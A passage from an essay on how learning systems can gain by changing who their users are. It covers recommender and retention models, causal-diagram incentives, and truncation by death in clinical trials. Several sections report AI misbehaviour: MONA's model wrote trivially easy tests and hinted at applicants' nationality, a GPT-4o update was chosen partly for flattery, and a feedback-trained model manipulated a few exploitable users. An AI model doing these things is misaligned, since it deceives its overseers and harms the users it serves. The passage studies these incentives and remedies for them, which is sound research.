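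The audience's diversity might well collapse even if the method worked perfectly, because good recommendations would still raise loyalty, and the types of user that visit most would still gain most. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a simulated platform on which one group crowds out another even though the recommender has no incentive to change its audience. Slower narrowing would therefore be a useful result, and the experiment should not judge success only by whether the audience is diverse at the end.

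Protecting loyalty also leaves the last path in the diagram open, so selection would still favour recommenders that make users' interests more predictable. If the designer protected interests as well, a recommendation could affect only the current click. On this very simple site, a recommender could then gain only by predicting what its current visitor will click.

### Tests on newer systems

The 2020 and 2022 experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 100 units and described each user with a few numbers. Recommender simulations have since become much richer, but researchers have mostly used them to study other questions. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate 5,000 shoppers in one simulation and 20,000 in another, and retrained the recommenders on the shoppers' choices over 15 rounds. Recommenders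 that generate a code for each item, as a language model generates text, generally kept users' recommendations more varied than older designs did. But every simulated shopper chooses an item in every round, so none can leave. The study also doesn't compare training with and without an incentive to change the audience.

*MONA* reports the closest test of removing an incentive from a language model. Its method keeps later rewards from influencing the training of earlier actions. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. When training on the test-writing step ignored the reward for passing, the model earned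 less measured reward and wrote better code. Writing easy tests resembles creating an easy audience, because both raise a later score by changing what it is computed on.

The incentive returned when approval for an early step depended on results. In a lending task, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan. When the researchers scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. The experiments with population-based training suggest that a company might also reveal the incentive again if it trained several models with the method from *MONA* and kept whichever had the best results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also treats a short planning horizon as only a partial remedy, because shortening the horizon can create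 other incentives to influence people.

Companies select among trained models by how users respond. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company tests promising versions on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one of several candidates stood out because users liked its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released that version even though the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had said it felt off.

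This resembles the selection step in population-based training, since a version can be chosen because of its effects on users after a conversation ends. But this selection happened only once, among a handful of candidates, and training had also rewarded flattery directly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so selection may have added little. Neither account gives evidence that the update changed the mix of people using ChatGPT.

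A language model might be able to raise its score by changing who is in its audience, even if it influences only a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that a model trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the ones it could exploit, even when they made up only 2 percent of users, and behaved normally with everyone else. Users did not leave in that experiment, but if they could, and the score were an average over those who stayed, a model might learn to be unhelpful only to the few whose departure would raise the average. A check on typical conversations would probably miss this.

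A method from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) could help detect such behaviour. Researchers train a model on invented documents so that it comes to believe its grader rewards one thing while someone else, such as the user, wants another, and then observe which of the two it follows. They could apply this to membership by training one copy of a support model on documents describing a grader that averages over current customers, and another copy on documents describing a grader that counts everyone who was a customer at the start of the month. Both sets would say that the company wants to keep its unhappy customers. If only the first copy began steering those customers towards a rival, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing the incentive.

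## A model retrained on the users who stay

The recommenders on the simulated news site could score higher with a narrower audience. But a group can also shrink even when training doesn't reward the learner for shrinking it. Suppose a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one accent, and some speakers with that accent stop using it. The company then retrains it on recordings from the people who remain, and the next version is even worse for that accent.

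Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, built a simple model of this loop. In each round, the users in group $k$ experience an average loss $R_k$, such as the share of their requests that the software gets wrong. A fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of them stay, and this fraction falls as the loss rises. A fixed number $b_k$ of newcomers then join, so the expected size of the group goes from $\lambda_k$ to

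$$\lambda_k' = \lambda_k\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

Engineers fit the next model to the current users by minimising the average loss over all of them. The engineers don't know which group each user belongs to.

In the first simulation, two clusters of 1,000 users share a classifier that draws one straight line through the data. One line works well for both clusters, but the best line for either cluster alone classifies only half of the other correctly. Users leave in proportion to their error rate, and 1,000 newcomers join each cluster every round. At first the classifier is accurate for everyone. Then chance errors leave slightly fewer users in one cluster, so the next line fits the other cluster slightly better, and the difference grows. In most runs, the smaller cluster's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 almost none of the users came from that cluster.

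"Almost none" must mean a tiny share of all users, because 1,000 new users still join each cluster every round. A cluster with an error rate of one half levels off at 2,000 users, when it loses as many as it gains. A cluster with hardly any errors keeps nearly everyone and grows by almost 1,000 users a round. The company would see its total users and average accuracy rise while the service became useless to one of the two clusters.

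### When an equal split tips over

A smaller example shows why the balance fails. Half of the users have the value 1 and half have −1. The model is a single number $\theta$, and a user with value $z$ has a loss of $(\theta - z)^2$. With equal groups, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. Let the fraction of users who stay be $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is their loss, so about 37 percent of each group stays. Equal numbers of newcomers to each group keep both groups at a constant size.

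Now let the first group be larger than its balanced size by a small fraction $\delta$, and the second smaller by the same fraction. The mean moves to $\delta$. The first group's loss falls to about $1 - 2\delta$, so the fraction who stay rises to about $e^{-1}(1 + 2\delta)$. In the next round the group's excess is $e^{-1}\delta$ from the extra members who stay, plus $2e^{-1}\delta$ from better retention, for a total of $3\delta/e$, or about $1.10\,\delta$. The imbalance therefore grows by about 10 percent a round, and $\theta$ drifts towards one group's value.

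Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition. For $k$ groups of equal size and equal loss, the balance is unstable if

$$\rho > \frac{k\,(1 - \nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

The left side measures how strongly a change in the mix of users shifts the groups' losses. In this example, the slopes of the two groups' losses at $\theta = 0$ are −2 and 2, and the curvature of the average loss is 2. Multiplying the slopes in pairs and dividing by the curvature gives a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere, and $\rho$ is its largest eigenvalue, 4. The right side is $2(e - 1)$, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, the equal split is unstable.

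If the loss is absolute rather than squared distance, the best estimate is the median. The median jumps to the larger group as soon as the sizes differ, so no retention function can keep the groups balanced.

### Whether the decline stops, and where people go

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) proved that a decline of this kind tends to continue. Their main assumption is that when a group's share rises, the next model keeps more of that group and less of the other. If the service also starts out small and growing, with the same mix of groups as its newcomers, a group's share keeps falling once it starts to fall.

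It need not fall to zero. When the characteristics of each group stay fixed, the ratio of group $a$ to group $b$ approaches

$$\frac{\beta_a\,(1 - \pi_b)}{\beta_b\,(1 - \pi_a)},$$

where $\beta$ is the number of newcomers per round and $\pi$ the fraction who stay in the long run. If newcomers arrive in equal numbers and the service keeps 90 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other, the ratio settles at four to one. A group with a steady supply of newcomers nearly vanishes only if almost nobody leaves the other group, as happened with the two clusters.

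Zhang and colleagues found that three common fairness rules did not prevent the decline. The rules required the same cut-off for both groups, equal false positive rates or equal approval rates. In simulations where users left because of errors, each rule produced a population made up mostly of one group, even in some cases where more newcomers came from the other. Equalising the two groups' losses kept their proportions the same as among newcomers, because users left in response to loss. A lender whose applicants leave because they are rejected would need a different rule. The researchers also trained classifiers on real income records, but those records don't show who leaves, so the researchers had to supply the retention rule themselves.

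With only one service, a user who leaves disappears from the model. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, let people move between several services. Each group spends more of its time on whichever service has the lower loss for it, and each service adjusts its model to its current users. The total loss across all groups and services then never rises. In the stable outcomes, apart from some fragile exceptions, each group uses a single service. A service may therefore lose an entire group whose members are better served elsewhere.

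Adding services lowers the total loss further but can raise the loss for some groups. Dean and colleagues saw both effects when they simulated 50 groups, starting with two services and repeatedly splitting one in half. Even when the total loss is as low as possible, a very small group can have a high loss, because its loss adds little to the total.

In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) ask how well each service would work for the whole population, including people who don't use it. In their model, a user follows a fixed habit with some probability and otherwise picks the service with the lowest loss. When habit decides at least half the time, one service can end up arbitrarily bad for the whole population, even though a single model could serve everyone well. In the market they construct for the proof, that service has zero loss on the users who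 prefer it by habit, so the company running it would find nothing wrong in its own data.

Lenders have a related problem because they learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that using data only from accepted applicants can misdirect retraining and undermine the usual guarantee that it converges.

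That guarantee comes from the theory of *performative prediction*, which studies models that change the data they later learn from. Repeated retraining converges if the population reacts weakly enough to each change in the model (*Performative Prediction*, 2023). But convergence means only that the model and the population stop changing, regardless of which users remain.

### One round or many

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which retraining converges on a population of only one group. Everyone in group A has the value 1, everyone in group B has the value 0, and the loss is again the squared distance from a single number $\theta$. A starts with 70 percent of users, and after each round its share rises by a tenth of the amount by which B's loss exceeds A's.

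The model with the lowest average loss is $\theta = 0.7$. A's loss is then 0.09 and B's is 0.49, so A's share rises by 4 points to 74 percent. Retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.74, which raises A's share to 78.8 percent. After five rounds B has 0.2 percent of users, and after the sixth it has none.

The causal diagram for one round of training looks like this:

```
members now ---> model now ---> each group's loss ---> average loss now

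members now ---> average loss now

each group's loss ---> members next round
```

The model affects who will be a member next round, but no arrow leads from next round's membership to this round's average loss. By the path criterion, there is therefore no instrumental control incentive on next round's membership. Current membership does affect the average loss, but the model can't change current membership because it is determined before the model is.

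A learner scored over several rounds is in a different position. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) analyses a provider that minimises its discounted loss over time. With two rounds, the utility depends on both averages, and the double arrows mark a new path:

```
model now ---> each group's loss now ---> average loss now

model now ===> each group's loss now ===> members next round ===> average loss next round
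```

Suppose that in Jin's example the learner minimises the sum of the average losses in two rounds, and that engineers refit the model to the remaining users in between. If A's share in the second round is $p$, the refitted model has an average loss of $p(1-p)$. The total is

$$0.21 + (\theta - 0.7)^2 + p(1-p), \qquad p = 0.6 + 0.2\,\theta,$$

which is smallest at $\theta = 0.75$. This learner accepts a slightly higher loss in the first round, 0.2125 instead of 0.21, because it drives out more of group B and makes the second round easier. Its total is 0.4000, compared with 0.4024 for the one-round model. If membership in the second round is reset to what it would have been under $\theta = 0.7$, the total rises to 0.4049, so the incentive is present.

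The timing of the measurement can also create an incentive to change the population within a single round. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* uses the term slow deployment for cases where people react to a model before anyone tests it, so the test uses the population that the model has already changed. In Jin's example, a one-round learner tested this way would choose a $\theta$ of about 0.83, partly to fit the users who will be left and partly to change who they are. B's share would fall to 23 percent, lower than under either of the other two learners. A company that trains on this month's customers and then compares candidate models by their results with next month's customers may be selecting for models that change who its customers are.

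### Harm without an incentive

In the one-round case, the learner has no incentive to harm membership, but ordinary training harms it anyway, so membership is not stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. They compare the difference between manipulability and instability to the difference between security and safety in computing. Requiring people to type a command's full name before it deletes their files prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop an attacker. Removing an incentive protects membership from something like an attack, whereas the group here shrinks through something closer to an accident.

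They regard stability as an empirical matter and one of degree. In the simple model with values of 1 and −1, one can calculate whether a small imbalance will grow. If users were less patient, so that the fraction who stay were $e^{-2R}$ instead of $e^{-R}$, the right side of the condition would rise to $e^2 - 1$, or about 6.4. That is more than 4, so small imbalances would die out, because 86 percent of the users in each round would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. A service that loses people quickly may therefore keep a more balanced membership than one that people seldom leave, provided that newcomers are balanced. To apply the calculation, a real company would have to measure how its users respond to errors.

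Carey later added the impact incentive, which covers this kind of harm, unlike the incentive concepts that Carey and colleagues first proposed. The incentive exists if, by a chosen measure of distance, every optimal policy moves the variable further than a threshold from where a baseline policy would have left it.

In Jin's example, if the baseline is $\theta = 0.5$, both groups have the same loss and B keeps its 30 percent. The optimal one-round model leaves B with 26 percent, so there is an impact incentive on membership for any threshold below 4 percentage points. If the baseline already minimises the average loss, the difference is zero and there is no impact incentive.

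A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if that variable and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if neither affects the other. Next round's membership and this round's average loss are both downstream of the model, so the one-round diagram admits an impact incentive on membership. The same is true of almost anything else that a widely used model affects. A designer can use the graph to see that a side effect is possible, but needs numbers like the ones above to find out whether it is large or harmful.

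### Protecting the worst-off group

A path-specific objective would select the same model as one-round training, and B would shrink just as fast. This is because fitting a model to current users already holds membership at its current value, which is one of the baselines that Farquhar and colleagues recommend. For the two-round learner, the objective brings $\theta$ from 0.75 back to 0.70, but B still loses four points in the first round instead of five.

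The designer could protect B by penalizing changes in membership, but would need to know who belongs to which group. The penalty would also give the agent an incentive to control membership, like the one the software company's agent had.

*Distributionally robust optimisation*, the remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose, needs no group labels. Instead of minimising the average loss over the actual users, it considers every population that could be made by giving some of those users more weight and others less, up to a limit. It then picks the model whose loss is lowest in the worst of these populations. The limit is a bound on the chi-squared divergence

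$$\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is a user's original weight and $q_i$ the new one. If the smallest group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of users, a bound of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ is large enough to include a population consisting of that group alone. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of any group, and pushing it down limits how badly any group can fare.

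Engineers can use an equivalent method that doesn't require searching through these populations one by one. They set a threshold, ignore every user whose loss is below it, and minimise the average squared amount by which the other users' losses exceed it. They then adjust the threshold until the bound on the worst-case loss is as low as possible.

In Jin's example, with $\alpha = 0.3$, the limit on divergence is about 5.4. A population of only B has a divergence of about 2.3, and a population of only A has a divergence of 0.4, so both are within the limit. The worst-case loss is therefore the higher of the two groups' losses, which is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$.

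| Training rule | $\theta$ | A's loss | B's loss | B's share next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in this round | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 26% |
| Average loss over two rounds | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 25% |
| Two rounds, membership held fixed | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 26% |
| Distributionally robust | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 30% |

This nearly triples group A's loss and raises the average loss over all users from 0.21 to 0.25. Hashimoto and colleagues connect their approach with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. They acknowledge that the approach inherits the objections to that view, including the charge of extreme risk aversion.

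In the simulation with two clusters, robust training kept the minority's accuracy at about 80 percent, and at 75 percent when the minority made up only 1 percent of the data. The researchers also tested an autocomplete system on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. One thousand online workers used the system to type tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. When the researchers projected these answers over many rounds, robust training raised median satisfaction among those assigned African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for those assigned Standard American English. Of these retention studies, this one comes closest to observing real departures, but the workers did not choose their dialect, and the study recorded only whether they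 said they would keep using the system.

The guarantee holds over many rounds only if the smallest group starts above the assumed share $\alpha$ and makes up more than that share of newcomers. The worst-case loss must also be low enough that departures don't later push the group below $\alpha$. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that this last condition is hard to verify in practice, and robust training may not meet it if no model works well for everyone. Jin and colleagues add that applying the standard method in every round can stop retraining from converging, and they propose alternative fairness mechanisms designed to preserve convergence.

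Robust training also doesn't distinguish a neglected group from bad data. A few users with corrupted records, or an attacker who submits strange ones, will have high losses and so receive extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the users it treats as worst off may not be the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

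Reweighting also can't help a group that has already left, because there is no data from that group to reweight. Narang and colleagues suggest collecting predictions about the missing people from other companies' models and training on those predictions. They prove that this limits the loss over the whole population if the other models are informative enough, for example if one belongs to a known market leader or if most of them work well for everyone. In tests based on film ratings, census records and product reviews, the method closed much of the gap for services that had been stuck with poor accuracy. A company without such competitors would have to find the people who left and collect new data from them.

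## A clinical trial in which some patients die before they are measured

A company could in principle find the users it lost and ask how they are, but patients missing from a medical trial may be dead. Suppose a hospital judges a treatment by patients' quality of life a year later. Patients who die within the year have no quality of life to record, a problem statisticians call *truncation by death*. The hospital then scores the treatment only on the survivors, and the treatment affects who survives.

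Take an invented population of 100 patients, with quality of life on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Patients | Number | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Survive only if treated | 20 | 0.40 | none |
| Die either way | 20 | none | none |

The treatment saves 20 patients and improves the outcomes of 60 others. But it lowers the survivors' average from 0.65 to (60 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.40) / 80 = 0.625, because the 20 patients it saves average only 0.40. An agent that chose treatments to maximise the survivors' average would withhold this one, and those 20 patients would die.

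*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) gives a more extreme example, in which the treatment saves 40 percent of patients and kills 20 percent. Treated survivors average 700 points and untreated survivors 750, although the patients who would survive with or without treatment gain 200 points from it. Rubin finds the same structure in schools, where pupils who drop out have no final test score, and in job training, where people without a job have no wage.

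Those cases are easier in one respect, because a designer who worries about people leaving can often choose an outcome that is still measurable after they leave. A former pupil can still sit a test, and Choi's study of Texas followed pupils into their late twenties to see whether they had work. A patient who dies can't be measured later, so the hospital has to decide whom to count.

### Counting all 100

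The hospital could count everyone it assigned to each treatment, whatever happened to them afterwards. In trials, this is called *intention-to-treat* analysis. Patients stay in their randomly assigned group even if they stop the treatment, switch to the other one or die. Assignment comes before treatment, so the treatment can't change who is in either group. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* takes this view of survival and examines the effect of the intention to treat on the whole population. Here that effect is easy to see, since 80 patients survive with treatment and 60 without.

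Quality of life is harder, because the hospital has to assign a score to patients who die. If that score is $v$, the treated group averages $0.50 + 0.20v$ and the untreated group averages $0.39 + 0.40v$. Treatment scores higher only if $v$ is below 0.55. If $v$ is between 0.40 and 0.55, the 20 rescued patients score lower than if they had died, but the gains of the other 60 survivors outweigh this loss.

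Rubin objects that assigning a number to death mixes facts with value judgements, and that people would disagree about the number. A weak 90-year-old might prefer a poor quality of life to death, while an Olympic athlete might not. The number can also hide a benefit. If the four groups in Rubin's example were equally large and death counted as 0, the gains and losses would cancel, and the treatment would appear to have no effect.

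*Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) accepts that such a composite score measures a real causal effect but notes that it mixes the effect on survival with the effect on quality of life. With death scored as 0, the invented treatment raises the average by 0.11, of which 0.08 comes from the lives saved and 0.03 from better health among the 60. Another treatment could raise it by the same amount without saving anyone. But a hospital that refuses to put a number on death still has to choose a treatment, and its choice will be consistent with some values of $v$ and not others.

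### Holding survival fixed

A path-specific objective that holds survival at its default doesn't require assigning a value to death if everyone in the baseline group would live under each action. If the default is no treatment, the agent is scored on the 60 patients who would live without treatment. They average 0.70 with treatment and 0.65 without it, so treatment scores 0.05 higher and the agent no longer gains from deaths.

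But it gets no credit for the 20 lives either. Suppose the drug also caused nausea that lowered the 60 patients' score to 0.64. The drug would then score 0.01 lower than no treatment, and the agent would withhold it even though it saves a fifth of all patients. A hospital would have to score survival separately, because it can't give up credit for keeping patients alive the way a company might give up credit for winning customers.

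If the default is treatment, the scored group grows to 80. The treated average is 0.625, and the untreated average is $(39 + 20q)/80$, where $q$ is the quality of life that the 20 would have had without treatment if they had lived. Treatment scores higher only if $q$ is below 0.55. This threshold is the same as for $v$ because both calculations weigh the same 20 patients against the same gain among the other 60. Unlike $v$, which is a judgement about death, $q$ is supposed to be a fact about people in a condition that never occurs.

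Researchers do ask for such facts. According to *Time-smoothed inverse probability weighted estimation of effects of generalized time-varying treatment strategies* (2025), the most common way to handle deaths before measurement, in one branch of work on treatments that vary over time, has been to imagine another, unspecified intervention that would "eliminate death". In *Conditional separable effects* (2020), Stensrud, Robins and colleagues doubt that knowing a cancer drug's effect in a world without death is useful to a doctor or patient.

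### The patients who would survive either way

In the invented example, everyone who survives without treatment also survives with it. In Rubin's example, the treatment would kill some of the people who survive without it, so they have no quality of life under treatment to compare. Only patients who would survive either way have a quality of life to measure both with and without treatment.

*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposed a general framework for such comparisons. It sorts people by the results they would have under each treatment. A patient who would live if treated and die if untreated belongs to the same class whichever treatment they receive, so the treatment can't move anyone between classes. The average effect among those who would live either way is called the *survivor average causal effect*.

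Nobody can directly observe which class a patient belongs to. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains what can be inferred from a trial if the treatment never shortens a life. Patients who survive untreated would also have survived with treatment, and patients who die despite treatment would also have died without it. But the treated survivors include both patients the treatment saved and patients who would have survived anyway. The untreated dead likewise include both patients the treatment would have saved and patients who would have died anyway.

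Suppose each patient's quality of life equals the figure for their class. The hospital then sees 60 treated survivors at 0.70 and 20 at 0.40, but doesn't know which 20 needed the treatment to survive. If they are the 20 at 0.40, the treatment raises the average quality of life of the other 60 by 0.05. If they are among those at 0.70, the other 60 average 0.60, and the treatment lowers their average by 0.05. The trial data fit both cases. If the treatment might also kill some patients, the hospital doesn't know how many would survive either way. With survival at 80 percent with treatment and 60 percent without, that group could be 40 to 60 percent of patients.

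A panel reported in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* discussed this problem, using the example of a vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would catch HIV with or without it. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that no one knows who those people are, in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra, who had used the method for the main analysis of a landmark trial, defended it and stressed that the vaccine in question was less likely to prevent infection. If a vaccine prevents few infections, most of the people who catch the virus would have caught it either way. By contrast, if a treatment saves many lives, many of the treated survivors would have died without it. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that such a class may be small or empty, which leaves its role in decisions unclear.

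### What experiments cannot show

Path-specific objectives have the same problem, because they also combine what happens under one action with what would have happened under another. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can determine a path-specific effect. They assume that the analyst knows the graph and has the results of every possible experiment, and that no hidden variable affects two of the others. Even then, the effect cannot be determined if some variable passes on the action's influence along both a permitted path and a blocked one. They call this variable a *recanting witness*, because the effect requires it to have the value it would take if the action had happened on one path, and the value it would take if the action had not happened on the other.

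Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. The direct danger from pneumonia must then depend on whether the patient gets it with AZT, while the antibiotics must depend on whether the same patient would get it without AZT. No experiment puts a patient in both conditions. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

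The membership diagram contains a recanting witness. An X again marks an arrow that the designer cuts.

```
decision ----->  outcomes  ----->  score

decision --X-->  membership  ----->  score

outcomes --X-->  membership
```

The score must use people's outcomes under the agent's actual decision, while who leaves must depend on their outcomes under the default. The designer could avoid needing both by cutting only the arrow from decision to membership, and experiments could then identify the effect. But the software company's agent would go back to annoying its unhappy customers until they left. Adding the second cut makes the objective safe, but experiments can then no longer identify it.

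Avin and colleagues prove their result with two models that give the same results in every experiment. The table below adapts both models to a service whose dissatisfied users leave. Each row covers a third of the users.

| Model | Satisfied under the default | Satisfied after the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes |
| A | yes | no |
| A | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| B | no | no |

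In both models, two thirds of users are satisfied under the default and one third after the action. The baseline group consists of the users who would have stayed under the default. After the action, none of them is satisfied in model A and half are in model B, so the path-specific score is 0 percent in A and 50 percent in B.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. They suggest either making further assumptions, which a designer can build into a simulator, or bounding the effect. In a simulator, the designer can replay the same random draws under both actions and see exactly who changes, but this doesn't show whether real users would change in the same way.

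They also point out that a bad estimate of the baseline still removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does. But an agent scored on the wrong list of people may choose the wrong action for those who should be on it.

### An assumption about two worlds at once

Even without a recanting witness, the calculation assumes *cross-world independence*. This means that $Y(a, m)$, the outcome under action $a$ with the blocked variable set to $m$, is statistically independent of $M(a')$, the value that variable would take under another action $a'$. For the hospital, a patient's quality of life on the treatment would have to be unrelated to whether they would survive without it.

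This assumption is false in the invented example, because the patients who need the treatment to survive do worse on it. If the hospital makes the assumption anyway, it assigns the 60 untreated survivors the average of all treated survivors, 0.625, and compares that with 0.65. The treatment then appears to do harm by 0.025, the same amount as in the survivor score that the hospital wanted to replace. If a test on admission could identify the 20 patients who need the treatment, the hospital could apply the assumption within each class and would get 0.05 again. Good records from before the decision are therefore more useful here than a larger trial.

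Researchers often adopt the assumption through their choice of model. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) explains that Pearl's structural models imply it because they treat the unexplained influences on different variables as independent. An older framework by James Robins does not imply it, because it restricts only what happens within a single experiment. Causal influence diagrams follow Pearl. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a field roughly divided into sceptics and advocates. The main objection is that no experiment can enforce the assumption, so none can refute it.

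In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) invent two studies to answer one defence of the assumption, that it is hard to think of a realistic case in which it fails while everything testable holds. Both studies concern ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In the first, researchers assign the drug at random, and participants can visit a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect in the eye. The second follows people outside the trial, who buy the drug in local shops and have no clinic. The researchers want to know how much the clinic would help if people took the drug as they do outside the trial.

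People who are more willing to take medicine buy the drug outside the trial and would accept the clinic's treatment inside it. Drug use outside the trial is therefore correlated with the clinic's benefit inside it. The correlation doesn't appear in either study, because chance decides who takes the drug in the trial and there is no clinic treatment to accept outside it. The usual formula would give a wrong answer, and no experiment on the setting, the drug and patients' eyesight could reveal the error, even if it assigned both the setting and the drug at random. Patience might cause the same problem among the users of an app, if patient people would stay under the default and also mind bad answers less.

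### Splitting the treatment in two

Robins and colleagues propose a different question that an experiment could answer. Their example, adapted from Pearl, concerns smoking and heart attacks. Suppose nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Someone who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then be a smoker with the blood pressure of a non-smoker, a condition that sounds like a mixture of two worlds. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can give them to people at random and check the prediction.

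Stensrud and colleagues apply this idea to truncation by death and call the result a *conditional separable effect*. The researcher describes two modified treatments, one that carries the original's effect on survival and another that affects only quality of life. Everyone gets the same version of the first, and the hospital randomly chooses who gets the second. Because the second doesn't affect survival, the same patients would survive in either arm, so the hospital can identify them and compare the arms directly. If survival differs between the arms, the assumption that the second treatment doesn't affect it is wrong.

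Stensrud and colleagues tried this on a trial of two drug combinations in 487 men with advanced prostate cancer. After a year, 79 percent of the men on docetaxel and estramustine were alive, compared with 72 percent of those on mitoxantrone and prednisone. Survivors' quality of life had fallen by 4.4 points in the docetaxel group and 9.1 in the mitoxantrone group. Stensrud and colleagues assumed that estramustine and prednisone have no effect on survival, and estimated how survivors on docetaxel would have done with prednisone instead of estramustine, a combination nobody in the trial had received. Their three methods gave falls of 5.5 to 6.1 points, but these estimates were too uncertain to show that either estramustine or prednisone was better. Only 152 of the 368 survivors had a quality-of-life measurement at one year.

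Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, reanalysed the same trial with measures that leave no patient out. Each man counts until the earlier of the dates on which he would die under the two treatments, and any extra time a treatment gives him is reported separately. For the invented patients, the hospital would report the gain of 0.05 among the 60 separately from the 20 extra lives at 0.40. If it also had measurements from earlier in the year, the other 40 would count for as long as they would have lived under both treatments.

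The choice of measure changed the estimated advantage of the docetaxel combination considerably.

| Quality of life compared | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| At each man's last measurement while alive | 0.9 |
| At the last measurement he would have reached under both treatments | 4.3 |
| At one year, among men who would survive either way | 6.0 |

A common benchmark for a difference that matters to patients is 5 points, and the choice of measure determines whether the estimate falls above or below it. All three estimates are also compatible with no difference. The extra survival was about 0.6 months, with no clear evidence on the quality of that time. Zhao and colleagues concede that their new measures still combine two worlds and rest on untestable assumptions. They also offer a version based on separable effects, for which the advantage was close to zero.

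The software company could split its agent in the same way, by testing a version that gives the same answers but never mentions the rival product. The condition on the other half, that the answers don't affect who stays, is harder to meet because better or worse answers do affect it. It might hold for a few weeks if customers can't leave until their contracts end. Stensrud and colleagues allow for such delays in medicine. They argue that if nobody can describe a plausible split, it is unclear what an effect "apart from survival" would mean in practice.

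### Patients who arrive later

A trial enrolls a fixed list of patients and makes one decision about each, whereas a hospital keeps admitting people and makes new decisions about them every month. Suppose a hospital scores an agent all year on the 100 patients it had in January, and ten more arrive each month. By December the newcomers outnumber the original patients, but what happens to the newcomers doesn't affect the score. Moving an hour of a nurse's time from a newcomer to someone on the January list could then raise the score and would never lower it.

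The hospital could draw up a new list every month. Newcomers would then count from the next decision, but patients who left would stop counting, like the software company's customer who cancelled by accident. Suppose 60 patients have a quality of life of 0.70 and 40 frailer patients have 0.40, for an average of 0.58. The agent's appointment system is so tiring that four of the frailer patients give up each month. After ten months, all 40 have left and the average is 0.70, although nobody is healthier. No single month's score rewarded the agent for these losses, because each used the list from the start of that month. But if the hospital chose among several agents by their latest score, it would still reward such losses.

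Counting only the people who would stay whatever the agent did becomes unworkable over many decisions. With two options a month, there are 4,096 possible sequences in a year, and a patient would have to stay under all of them to be counted. Even with a single choice of treatment, the group changes over time, as *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) warns. In the prostate trial, it shrank at each follow-up. The estimate for this group favoured one treatment at three months and the other at six months and a year, but Zhao and colleagues caution against reading that as a trend, because the three estimates describe different groups of men.

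A rolling list avoids some of this. Each patient joins on arrival and counts for a fixed period, say two years, even if they stop being a patient. The newer transplant measure, which follows people after they leave the waiting list, comes close to this. The hospital would have to trace those who leave and decide how to count those who die. Carrying forward a dead patient's last measurement treats death as no loss, though the method may look neutral.

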